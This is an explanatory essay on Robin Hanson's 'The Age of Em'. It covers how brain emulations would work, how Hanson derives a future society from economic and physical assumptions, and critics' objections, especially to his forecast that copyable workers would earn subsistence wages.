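# Using social science to describe future societies of digital minds

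## Brain emulations and the idea of forecasting a whole society

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether its makers copied it from a brain or built it by training. Novelists and philosophers have discussed such minds for decades, mostly asking whether they are possible and whether they would be conscious. A few writers have asked what a society full of them would be like, including who would work, what the work would pay and how the workers would live. They apply ordinary economics, sociology and history to a few stated assumptions about the technology. The fullest attempt is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who also has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer. The digital minds in the book are all software copies of human brains.

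Some authors use "digital mind" more narrowly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, reserves the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. A forecast of wages or city sizes doesn't need that condition, because it depends on how digital minds behave. A copied brain that acts like the original will look for work and argue with colleagues whether or not it feels anything.

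### What an em is

Hanson uses "em", short for brain emulation, to mean a software model of a particular person's brain that responds to inputs much as that brain would. The older term is "upload". Making an em, as the book's *Introduction* describes it, would involve scanning a human brain to record its cells and their connections, then building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. With real or simulated eyes, ears and a mouth, the model could hold a conversation and do a job.

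In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained the idea to the science journalist John Horgan by comparing it to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write something similar, or can write an emulator, a layer of software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the old program on it unchanged. Writing an emulator requires no understanding of the old program. Likewise, an engineer who knew how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones could copy a mind without knowing how it thinks.

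*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, down to some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Hanson's forecasts need emulations because an employer wants a worker who can cope with situations that no record of the original person covers.

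Brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There must be a level of detail, somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain, below which events make no difference to what happens at larger scales. Computers have such a level, so an emulator can reproduce a chip's logic without tracking its electric currents. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop placed the level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside the cells, and thought this would require scans with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers.

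### The three technologies

An em requires cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson told Horgan that none of the three was good enough yet, but that all probably would be within about a century.

By September 2025, researchers had mapped the full wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The cost of tracing one neuron had fallen from an estimated \$16,500, for the first map of a worm's nervous system, to about \$100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than \$8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, though with much simplified neurons. Memory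 and communication between chips now limit these simulations more than processing power does.

The cell models may be the hardest part. No one can yet reliably predict how a neuron will behave from its shape and connections. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers also do not know which biological details a faithful copy must include. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

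The order in which the three technologies mature would shape the transition. Hanson expects it to be broad and anticipated if cheap computers come last, but narrow and surprising if cell models do.

### Copies, speeds and bodies

An em starts out psychologically identical to the person whose brain was scanned. In an interview with Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson remarked that someone would first have to convince the em that it was the copy. He also assumes that engineers could make only small tweaks to it, because the brain is too complicated and too poorly understood for them to rearrange. This assumption is what allows social scientists to apply findings about humans to ems. Ems differ from humans in that they run on computers.

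The largest difference is copying. A new copy has the same memories, skills and personality as the em it came from, and the two then drift apart as their experiences differ. Hanson calls all the ems copied from one original person a clan. An em could learn a trade once and then be copied to make a thousand trained workers. It could also split off a spur, a copy made for one short task and then ended or retired. Many people would call ending a spur a death. Hanson disagrees, and in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book* he asked Michael Cerullo to imagine starting a party by taking a drug that would erase all memory of the evening. Few guests would think at midnight that they were about to die. Ems could see spurs in the same way, as parts of their lives that they will not remember, and competition would favor the ems who did. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review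 in Reason, objects that each spur would be a fully aware person with its own identity, and describes this as a huge potential source of conflict.

Ems can also run at different speeds. Faster hardware lets an em think more thoughts per second, and Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. Subjective time, the time a mind experiences, passes faster for a faster em. An em at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand days, or about two years and nine months, in one day on the clock.

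That speed is Hanson's guess for the typical em. His reasoning, which he explained on the podcast Future Thinkers' *FTP030*, illustrates how he combines economics and physics to estimate details of daily life. He expects the em economy to double about every month, and jobs to change at about the same pace. A worker who wants to learn a trade once and practice it for a subjective century would have to run about 1,200 times faster than a human to fit that century into a month. The speed of light discourages going much faster. People do not notice a delay shorter than their reaction time, about a tenth of a second. For an em running a thousand times faster, the limit is a ten-thousandth of a second, in which a signal can travel 15 kilometers and back. A much faster em would notice a lag when talking to others across its own city. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the economy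 doubles monthly.

Finally, an em needs no biological body. Most would do office work in virtual reality, where a beautiful room costs no more than an ugly one and nobody has to be hungry, ill or dirty. Those doing physical work would use robot bodies. Faster minds would need smaller bodies that could keep up with them, about two millimeters tall at a thousand times human speed. Ems would still have to pay for hardware, electricity, cooling and space.

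### Equilibrium, labor and subsistence

Hanson mostly uses first-year economics, such as the idea of equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state that lasts because nobody in it can gain by acting differently. If cafés keep opening on a street until one more would lose money, the number of cafés has reached equilibrium. Hanson told Fitch that he describes the equilibrium of the em era and mostly leaves aside the transition into it, because an equilibrium should be easier to understand.

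The supply of labor is the amount of work people will do at each wage, and the demand for labor is the amount employers will buy at each wage. The wage settles where the two match. When workers are scarce, employers give them only the most valuable tasks. As more workers arrive, the newcomers get less valuable tasks and employers will pay less for their work, so demand slopes downward. Future Thinkers asked Hanson whether an em economy might be socialist. He answered that competitive markets with little regulation are an economist's "first cut", and that regulation could change the result somewhat, but not enough to bring back the present world.

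A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker alive and productive. Through most of history people earned little more than that, because population grew about as fast as output. Hanson expects wages to return to this level once factories can make workers as quickly as machines. An em living at subsistence would work half or more of its waking hours and barely cover the cost of its hardware and power, though it would not go hungry.

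### From the 1994 essay to the 2016 book

Hanson started a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1993 and began the project over his first Christmas break, when he applied the economics he had just learned to uploads. He published the result as *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) in the small magazine *Extropy*. He admitted that the future is hard to predict, and that so many changes may come first that our view of it fades into fog. Uploads seemed to him an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog".

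Hanson argued that if designing intelligence from scratch turned out to be extremely hard, computers would match the brain's power well before programmers could write software as capable as a person. Human labor would still be valuable then, so uploads would be productive workers and making them would be profitable. Once it became profitable, the world would change sharply, and in much the same way whatever had happened in the meantime. Hanson granted that many AI researchers disagreed with the premise, and it now looks less plausible. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in 2025 thought trained AI was more likely than brain simulation to produce the first digital minds.

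The essay already contains much of the later book, including the falling wages, the loans that would pay for new copies, and the few originals whose copies would fill most jobs. Hanson then mostly set the subject aside for twenty years. He told Cerullo that it had first drawn him because people debated whether an em would be conscious or would be the same person, and neglected what a world of ems would be like. When the book found a publisher, Hanson reported in *Oxford To Publish The Age Of Em* that 137 readers had commented on a 62,000-word draft and that the text had since grown to 212,000 words. Oxford University Press published it in June 2016, and a longer paperback followed in 2018.

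### The em world, and the question it raises

In the book's main scenario, many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few hot, crowded cities, where racks of computer hardware fill about half the space and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. Most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em work, and at any moment most are spurs. They are able, hardworking and fond of their jobs, and they earn barely enough to exist. The economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans can no longer compete for wages. They live far from the em cities, mostly in comfort, on returns from their investments in the em economy. Something else may replace this era after only a year or two of calendar time, which a typical em experiences as a millennium or more.

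Whether ems will ever exist is a question for neuroscientists and engineers. It is harder to judge whether social science can reliably describe the society that would follow if they did. Hanson wrote the book partly to disprove the common view that nobody can foresee how a disruptive technology will change society. As Fitch notes, he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. He also told Horgan that any scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening deserves a book, and that this one qualifies. The two figures are compatible, because even if the em world arrives, a book with hundreds of guesses about it will get some of them wrong. The figures don't establish how many guesses must be right for the forecast to be worth having.

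Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, writing on the economics site Econlib (2016), accepted the technology for the sake of argument but objected that the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". His objection is to the social science, so better brain scans would not answer it.

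## How a society is derived from a few assumptions

Caplan's complaint about rigor is hard to judge without seeing how Hanson gets from an assumption about technology to a detail as small as when an em takes a break. His procedure has few steps, and some of its results require only basic arithmetic.

### The procedure

Hanson starts with a few assumptions, chiefly that engineers can emulate brains cheaply, copy the emulations and run them at different speeds. He then collects findings from many fields that bear on such a world, ranging from laws of physics and textbook economics to single measurements. One measurement, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, gives the ages at which painters, novelists and film directors do their best work. Hanson uses it to argue that most working emulations will be near the age of peak productivity.

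Hanson chooses the most likely option when one stands out. When several seem about equally likely, or he cannot tell, he chooses a simple one that is easier to analyze. He also checks that the parts fit together. The result is a baseline scenario, a single detailed description that he intends as the center of a cluster of similar ones. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation, quotes these rules in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* and describes the default behind them, which is that people and markets behave as they have in the past or as mainstream models predict, unless something elsewhere in the scenario gives a strong reason for change.

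In the *Introduction*, Hanson explains that he starts with physics and electrical engineering, moves on to economics and business, and ends with sociology and psychology. The order matters because later steps use the results of earlier ones. For example, he gets the cost of running minds faster and the delay on a signal from physics. He combines these with some economics to derive a typical speed for workers, then infers social classes from differences in speed. A mistake in an early step therefore affects every conclusion that depends on it.

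The rule about simple options has a similar effect. Hanson's estimates of the em economy's doubling time ranged from about a week to a few months, and he settled on one month to give the rest of the book a number to use. The typical em's speed of a thousand times human depends on that number. When the speed reappears in a chapter on cities or romance, it looks like a finding, though part of it was a choice made for convenience.

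### The premises

Besides the hardware, the em case needs four premises. The most important is that an em behaves as the human it was copied from would. Without this premise, research on how humans tire, save or quarrel would not apply to ems.

The scenario also requires that engineers understand brains too poorly to make more than small tweaks, since findings about people would not describe a mind that employers had redesigned. Hanson thinks engineers might weaken an em's inclination toward art, sex or parenting, but he doubts that they could remove a major human capacity. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, counts this among the book's most uncertain premises, along with the related one that ems will live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds human-level AI from scratch. Hanson assumes tweaks could raise intelligence by at most a factor of two and argues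 that this would change little. McCluskey finds the reasons somewhat plausible but expects few skeptics to accept them. He adds that if small changes to an emulated bonobo could produce a superhuman mind, brains would be easier to improve than the scenario allows.

Hanson assumes strong competition, which lets him forecast how ems will behave without knowing what they intend. He expects most ems to accept making spurs because employers will copy the willing few until those copies fill most jobs. This selection argument fails if competition is weak, because the reluctant majority can then keep their jobs while still avoiding making spurs.

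The last premise is that regulation does not stop any of this. A worldwide limit on copying would keep labor scarce, and most of the scenario would no longer follow. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could impose such a limit, but he expects it to fail because it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Many legal regimes could govern the creation of ems, and he does not try to predict the details. Most of the book assumes only that people usually create ems to fill jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware.

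### Travel

Hanson expects ems to make few physical journeys, because a journey feels longer to a mind that runs faster. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a one-hour flight would feel like a thousand hours, or about 42 days. The em could instead send its mind electronically to hardware at the destination, or stay where it is and meet people in virtual reality.

An em could also slow itself down so that the flight felt like an hour. Its colleagues would still live through 42 days, and its job would have changed by the time it returned.

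This derivation uses the speed of ems, the speed of vehicles, the existence of an electronic alternative and almost nothing from psychology except that people dislike wasting time. It also holds if the assumed speed of ems is wrong by a factor of ten. At a hundred times human speed the flight would still take four subjective days, and at ten thousand times it would take more than a year. Hanson applies the same reasoning to goods, which he expects ems to make close to where they use them, and to space travel. He thinks ems will hardly attempt space travel, because a six-month voyage to another planet would last a typical em 500 years.

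Sending minds electronically is the weak point, because anyone who intercepted one would have a copy of a worker, with all its skills and secrets. Hanson calls this mind theft and expects ems to fear it more than the death of one copy. If networks were never secure enough to send minds, ems would stay put or send someone they could spare.

### Work and rest

The length of a working session depends on a behavioral parameter, a measured quantity of human behavior. Hanson cites research in which mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it by about 1% a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and recovery takes about six minutes. At that rate, breaks take up about one minute in eleven, which Hanson rounds to a tenth of the workday.

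Hanson's figure of not much more than an hour or two between breaks is reasonable, but it depends on how much time is lost to each interruption as well as on the two fatigue rates. If only the rates mattered, a one-minute break after every ten minutes of work would be better than hour-long sessions, because it would use up the same share of the day and leave the worker fresher on average. Workers must therefore also lose time when they are interrupted, for example in getting back into a task. Output is highest with sessions of about an hour if each interruption wastes two minutes, and with sessions of nearly two hours if it wastes eight.

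At the end of a work session, a tired human has to recover before starting again, but a tired spur can end or retire while a rested copy takes the next task. Hanson therefore expects employers to design many tasks to take about an hour, and many spurs to last about that long. Slate Star Codex describes a more extreme case, in which an em surgeon performs five operations a day. The hospital saves a copy of the surgeon after one full night's sleep. When the working copy gets tired, it finishes its operation, and the hospital deletes it and starts the saved copy on the next patient, so the surgeon never has to sleep again. This works only in jobs where the worker doesn't need to remember anything from one task to the next. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but lose the chance to learn from what they do.

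This argument depends much more on its premises than the one about travel did. Ems must tire as humans do, and engineers must be unable to tweak the tiredness away. The rate at which ems tire is also open to question. *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers*, an article in The Conversation by a fatigue researcher, describes a Second World War-era experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. Participants watched a clock hand for up to two hours, looking for rare jumps of twice the usual distance. Their performance dropped steeply within the first half hour and declined more gradually after that. The researcher's group has also found that setting goals can reduce fatigue. Watching a clock hand is duller than most office work, so the experiment does not refute Hanson's figure, but it gives reason to doubt that one constant rate fits every job. The length of an em's break is a rough guess,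 but the prediction that employers will replace tired copies is safer because it requires only that ems tire and that fresh copies are cheap.

### Retirement

Minds become less flexible with experience, and Hanson expects younger ems to outcompete an old one within a few subjective centuries. The old em must then live on its savings, which will be small if it has earned a subsistence wage. It can make them last longer by running more slowly.

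Alexander illustrates this with invented figures. Running an em at normal speed costs \$100 a year. The retiring em has saved \$10 and invests it at 1%, which earns 10 cents a year. Because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, the affordable speed is

savings × interest rate ÷ yearly cost at normal speed = \$10 × 0.01 ÷ \$100 = 1/1,000.

At a thousandth of normal speed, the em can continue indefinitely, experiencing about one week every twenty years. It could run twice as fast if it had saved twice as much. Alexander also describes a grimmer plan, in which thousands of copies pool their savings. On the day they retire, one copy chosen at random continues and the rest end.

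The calculation uses a fact about hardware and ordinary interest arithmetic, and its only psychological assumption is that an em would rather live slowly than not at all. But the hardware fact needs a correction, because running an em more slowly reduces only some of its costs. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's reasoning about the speed of the slowest ems, in which the main costs are computing and memory. An em at half speed needs about half as much computing, but it still needs enough memory to store its whole mind. If storage cost 5 cents a year in Alexander's example, only 5 cents would be left for computing, and the em would run at one two-thousandth of normal speed. If storage cost 10 cents, nothing would be left for computing, and the em could not run.

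The interest rate of 1% a year makes sense if the years are the em's own. In calendar years, it would be far too low for an economy that doubles every month. A typical em experiences about 83 years in a calendar month, and an economy that doubles in 83 years grows by a little under 1% a year. If savings grow about as fast as the economy, the retiree would slow from a thousand times human speed to roughly human speed. The example therefore fits the rest of the scenario, though the retiree would run much faster than Alexander had in mind.

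In either case, somebody must keep paying the interest and running the machine. Hanson accepts that a slow retiree's lifespan depends on the stability of em civilization. An em running at a thousandth of human speed would experience the whole em era, including any wars and bankruptcies, as less than a day.

### Citations and the steps taken from them

In *My Questions For Bryan*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked critics to accept his premises, setting aside how likely they are, and judge each forecast derived from them by how well it agrees with simple, widely accepted academic theory.

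Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found places where the book falls short of this standard. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) welcomed the use of social science but called some of the extrapolations "strained". His example was Hanson's claim that ems would still benefit economically from crowding into cities, which Hanson supported with a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centers. Baum agreed that the data centers are large and that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but pointed out that large data centers do not imply large em cities. Machines may share a building because they can share power and cooling, which is no evidence that the minds running on them would gain from having neighbors.

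Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, that urban economists understand in some detail the forces for and against clumping. Travel congestion is one of the main forces against it, and ems who meet in virtual reality would cause far less congestion. Most of the forces in favor would remain, so he considers large em cities a safe prediction. This is a better argument than the one Baum criticized, but it defends only the claim, not the citation.

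It also assumes that being close together would still have benefits, which Caplan disputed. He noted that telecommuting has done little to change cities so far, and asked why virtual beings would need to live near one another at all. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson answered that fast ems would notice signal delays across a city, that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical work, and that all ems need hardware that someone must maintain. The point about delays is the strongest because it follows from the speed of light and the speed of ems, without relying on how human cities grew.

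Baum also suspected that Hanson's tastes had shaped the scenario. The book spends several pages on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and Hanson has promoted these markets for decades. Hanson replied that futurists routinely imagine better machines but assume institutions won't improve, and that a more competitive world should adopt better institutions too. His reply is consistent with his premises, but it leaves him with two default assumptions, that things stay as they are and that competition brings in whatever is most efficient. His procedure has no rule for choosing between them, and prediction markets have had only mixed success in today's competitive economy.

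Caplan tried to score the whole book on Econlib (2016), putting Hanson at the 20th percentile of social scientists for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. Hanson then challenged him to check five random pages, and after doing so Caplan judged the book about 80% wrong. Hanson went through the 23 claims Caplan had picked and set four aside, mostly as misreadings or quibbles. Of the other 19, Caplan disputed 12, or 63%. Half of those disputes came from Caplan's belief that employers would copy the most docile and robot-like people they could find. Without that belief, the share of disputed claims falls to about a third. The sample is tiny and the rescoring is Hanson's own, but the results suggest that the choice of premises matters at least as much as how carefully each step is reasoned. Caplan said he wished Hanson had spent far more time defending the foundations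 against alternatives.

### Setting consciousness aside

Hanson means to leave the debate about em consciousness to others, but Caplan thinks he only pretends to. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It, Caplan argues that Hanson tacitly assumes throughout the book that ems are as human as its readers. His evidence is that Hanson writes so little about biological humans. Hanson invites readers to imagine the lives of their "descendants" and means ems, while Caplan, like almost everyone, would take the word to mean biological people. In a short summary on Econlib, Caplan writes that an author who was truly undecided about em consciousness would have given biological humans about half the book, and he puts their actual share at "more like 2%".

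Hanson treated this as a complaint about language and emphasis. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he explained that it was hard to avoid the ordinary words for people while applying the human sciences to ems on every page. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short. Caplan called this second explanation bizarre, because in Hanson's own scenario biological humans become very rich and stop working almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their politics and religion. He argued that ignoring them makes sense only if the ems are conscious.

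The three derivations depend only on how ems behave, so Caplan's objection does not affect them. An economist could also study ems without assuming they are conscious, just because they do nearly all the work. But some of Hanson's statements go beyond behavior, such as that ems "think and feel like humans" and that being an em seems good to most of them. A reader who doubts that software can feel has no reason to accept these statements, even if the economics is sound.

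Hanson defends the 2% less convincingly than he defends the language. In his chapter summaries, he also writes that humans are marginal to the em world and their outcomes are therefore harder to predict, which is a better reason than the claim that little happens to them. But he compares them to today's retirees, whose spending, voting and churchgoing social scientists have studied at length, and he could have applied the same procedure to that research.

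## Why wages would fall to subsistence when workers can be copied

Many of Hanson's forecasts about how ems work and retire depend on ems earning no more than a subsistence wage. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) called rapidly falling wages "a very robust prediction" that only a draconian worldwide intervention could stop. Caplan disputes much else in Hanson's book, but in a post on Econlib he reported near-complete agreement with Hanson that intelligent machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only their subsistence, while humans go on consuming well above it.

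### The argument

Hanson's 1994 essay makes the case with the example of a contract lawyer who has become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her job, spouse or possessions, so she agrees only if she thinks its life would be worth living on what a contract lawyer earns. If the pay is well above her minimum, she will agree even when the copy has to borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan out of its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage for contract law has dropped to her minimum. Other lawyers may refuse to be copied, but that does not protect their jobs, and most contract lawyers end up being copies of the one who would accept the least.

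Wages would fall to subsistence only if four conditions hold. First, copying must be cheap and fast, and must produce a trained adult. Second, at least a few capable ems must agree to be copied for low-paid work. Third, no one can have the power to stop all of these ems, and the ems must be unable to agree among themselves to keep wages up. Fourth, lenders must be free to fund any copy that looks likely to repay.

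Hanson explains in a footnote that by "a few" he means enough ems that they cannot effectively conspire. A single willing lawyer would not be enough, because a lone supplier could stop copying while the wage was still high.

The details of the hardware matter much less. Damien Broderick had imagined ems running on anything from an expensive supercomputer to a brain the size of a grain of sand. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: overpopulation*, a mailing list message, that these possibilities differ in the size of each em's hardware and the initial number of ems, but that wages fall to subsistence in all of them.

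### The wage formula

Hanson gave a more exact version in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage in each occupation falls until it covers only the hardware an em runs on, each copy's share of what the original training cost, and enough extra to make it worthwhile for a second capable em to enter the trade. As an hourly wage, this is

w = h + T ÷ (n × H) + p

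where h is the hourly cost of hardware, T is the cost of training one em, n is the number of copies, H is the number of hours each copy works, and p is the premium that keeps a second competitor in the trade.

Suppose that hardware costs \$2 an hour, training costs \$1 million, and each copy works 10,000 hours. If we ignore the premium and any interest on the training loan, the wage depends on the number of copies as follows.

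| Copies | Training cost per hour worked | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$100 | \$102 |
| 1,000 | \$0.10 | \$2.10 |
| 1,000,000 | \$0.0001 | about \$2 |

Human workers are always in the top row, because each has to go through school and training separately. That is one reason skilled people earn so much today, and copying would remove it. The em in the top row is no better off than the others. Of its \$102, \$100 goes to whoever paid for the training and \$2 to the owner of the hardware. The formula gives the price of an hour's work, not the em's standard of living, which is at subsistence in all three rows.

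The premium exists because competition is risky. Once two clans have each spent \$1 million on training, each can win customers by undercutting the other, down to \$2 an hour. At that wage, neither recovers its million. A clan that expects a price war will stay out of the trade unless the wage includes a premium. In an occupation with a million jobs, the million dollars is spread over billions of hours of work, so the premium can be tiny. An occupation with ten jobs may never attract a second clan, and its wage could stay high. The prediction of subsistence wages therefore applies to common jobs, which would employ nearly all ems.

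### Selection among values

If everyone's values stayed the same, wages would stop falling at the lowest pay that any capable em accepted, which could be well above the cost of hardware. Hanson concedes in the 1994 essay that few people who would make productive ems would work for subsistence today. He still expects wages to fall to subsistence, because copying changes which values are common.

An em that accepts low pay gets copied more often, and its copies have exactly its values, unlike children, who often reject their parents' values. The next round of copying therefore starts from a population willing to work for less. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since their copies would be the most likely to repay their loans. Soon most ems would descend from those few people. After that, wages could fall further only as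 fast as the ems' values changed with age or hardship.

Hanson took the underlying theory from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990), a model in which people's preferences affect how many descendants they leave. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. People also save at what economists call the golden rule rate, which gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption.

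In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins (2013) considers the main result close to obvious but points out that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. Hanson would answer that evolution has not caught up with industrial life, which has lasted only about a dozen human generations, and he regards the small families of modern Europe as a temporary aberration. Ems would catch up faster because a new generation takes only as long as making a copy. But the low saving could also mean that the model leaves out something important, such as risks that hit everyone at once, so the model is better evidence for the direction of selection than for how far selection goes.

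Selection would favor the lineages that earned the best long-term return on everything they spent, including spending on skills and leisure, so it would not make ems as poor as possible. An em that copied itself freely because it liked company would have many copies for a while, but they would earn too little to pay for more. An em that was too reluctant to copy itself would also lose ground. Hanson therefore expects ems to keep the rest breaks that make them more productive and give up "frills" that do not earn back their cost. Raising children would be one of these frills, since copying an adult is so much cheaper.

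### Malthusian economies before 1800

The em economy would be in a Malthusian equilibrium, in which population grows until income per head falls to subsistence. Thomas Malthus described this mechanism in 1798. Many economic historians think all human societies worked this way until about 1800.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, express the theory in a few equations. The amount of land is fixed, so output per worker falls as the number of workers rises. Parents spend a share γ of their income y on children, and each surviving child costs ρ to raise, so each adult has γy ÷ ρ children. (The model gives every child a single parent.) The population is stable when this number equals one, which happens when

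y = ρ ÷ γ.

In this model, long-run income depends only on the cost of a child and the share of income that parents spend on children, not on technology. A better plow raises incomes for a time, but then more children survive, and income returns to its old level with more people sharing the land. For ems, copying would make a new worker much cheaper, and selection would favor lineages that spent more of their income on copies. Both changes would lower the income at which the population stops growing.

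*A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2006) makes the best-known case that history fits the theory. World population grew from perhaps 100,000 people in 100,000 BC to 770 million in 1800, an average of only 2.005 surviving children per woman. Clark infers that technology typically improved by well under 0.1% a year, slowly enough for population growth to absorb all the gains. He also finds some support for selection, since the richest men in England between 1250 and 1800 left twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Ems would turn wealth into descendants more directly, by buying copies.

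Ashraf and Galor tested Malthusian theory across countries. They used the number of years since a region took up farming as a stand-in for its level of technology, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. In 1500, a country whose land was 1% more productive had a population about 0.58% denser, and one with a 1% longer history of farming had a population about 1.09% denser. Neither had a statistically significant effect on income per head. The evidence on income is weaker, because estimates of medieval incomes exist for far fewer countries. Ashraf and Galor also had to check whether the historian who compiled the estimates had built Malthusian assumptions into them.

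Other historians dispute Clark's account of England. Clark, Cummins and Smith (2012), in *Malthus, Wages, and Preindustrial Growth*, summarize their view that England and the Netherlands grew substantially richer between 1200 and 1800, and that daily wage records make medieval workers look better off than they were. They reply with evidence from occupations listed in wills, which shows that only about 60% of English workers were in farming in 1560–1579 and again in 1653–1660. A poor country needs most of its people to grow food, so such a low share suggests that incomes were already high.

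The dispute matters less for ems than it might seem, because even the critics describe growth that took six centuries. Both sides accept that subsistence, in this theory, is whatever income keeps the population stable, which can be far above what a body needs. That is more awkward for Hanson. An English farm laborer's daily wage would buy about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine pounds in 1650, and Clark counts both as subsistence because the population was stable in both years. Two pounds a day would have kept the laborer fit for work. So history supports the claim that better technology need not make people richer when the population can grow to match, but it doesn't show that wages fall to the minimum needed to keep a worker working. Hanson's argument for that further drop depends on cheap copying and on selection.

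Industrial societies escaped subsistence wages because technology began to improve much faster and families became smaller. Both would be harder for ems to achieve. An economy can outgrow a human population because people can only have babies so fast, but it can't easily outgrow workers made in its own factories. Smaller families raise incomes only if the people who want them are not soon outnumbered by those who don't.

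### Clans with pricing power

Clans are the groups most likely to hold wages up, because their members share the same interests and can trust one another. Hanson thinks they would have to coordinate to some extent, since a clan whose copies undercut one another down to \$2 an hour would never recover its training costs. Only clans that controlled their own prices would survive. An agreement on prices would be hard to enforce, though, because a copy about to be shut down for lack of work has a strong reason to break it and accept a lower wage.

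Even a disciplined clan has to compete with other clans, which limits how much it can charge. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback of his book, Hanson estimates that limit. He assumes that ems come from about 10 billion people whose productivity is distributed as wages are today. The best person in the world at a task would then be four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. If the clans copied from these two people do not collude, the best clan can earn about 3% above the competitive wage, enough to pay for 20 extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour workday. If they collude against the third-best clan, the best gets 30 minutes and the second gets 10. After allowing for larger gaps at the top and some further collusion, Hanson estimates two to six minutes of leisure per hour of work. A reader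 objected that whoever controls the clan might spend the surplus on something other than the workers' leisure, and Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious the surplus would go to leisure.

Doubling the wage would take a much larger cartel. On Hanson's assumptions, between one and seven million people would be at least half as productive as the best. Lenders could profitably copy any of them once the wage had doubled, so the cartel would have to recruit them all or keep them out.

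The fall to subsistence wages depends on scanning being cheap enough that millions of people are available to copy. In a 1994 essay, Hanson considers a case in which scanning is very expensive and billions of copies of the first few dozen people fill almost every job. A few dozen clans of copies could collude much more easily than a few million, so wages could stay well above subsistence until scanning got cheaper.

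### Laws and taxes

*The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), an email exchange published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, contains the fullest argument about regulation. The bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a book. He wanted ems to have the protections that human workers have won, such as minimum wages, limits on hours and collective bargaining. He suggested that ems might have the right to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. Hanson answered that any law that raised em wages a lot would do so by preventing most ems from existing. Hughes agreed that it would reduce their number but saw nothing wrong with that, because he thought only people who already exist have rights.

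They disagreed more about enforcement. Hanson imagined that hardware for an em costs \$1 a year and the law sets the wage at \$100 a year. An em wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hiring them legally would cost \$1 million a year, while running 10,000 hidden copies of himself would cost \$10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. The copies would not complain, so the authorities would have to inspect every computer that could run an em efficiently. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times the unregulated level.

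Hughes replied that people also evade today's labor laws, and that nobody takes this as a reason to abolish them. Automatic monitoring could make these laws cheap to enforce, just as cameras and trackers could for speed limits.

A hidden workforce large enough to lower wages everywhere would need so much power and cooling that a government could find it. Hanson's tenfold limit is a guess, and cheap monitoring would raise it.

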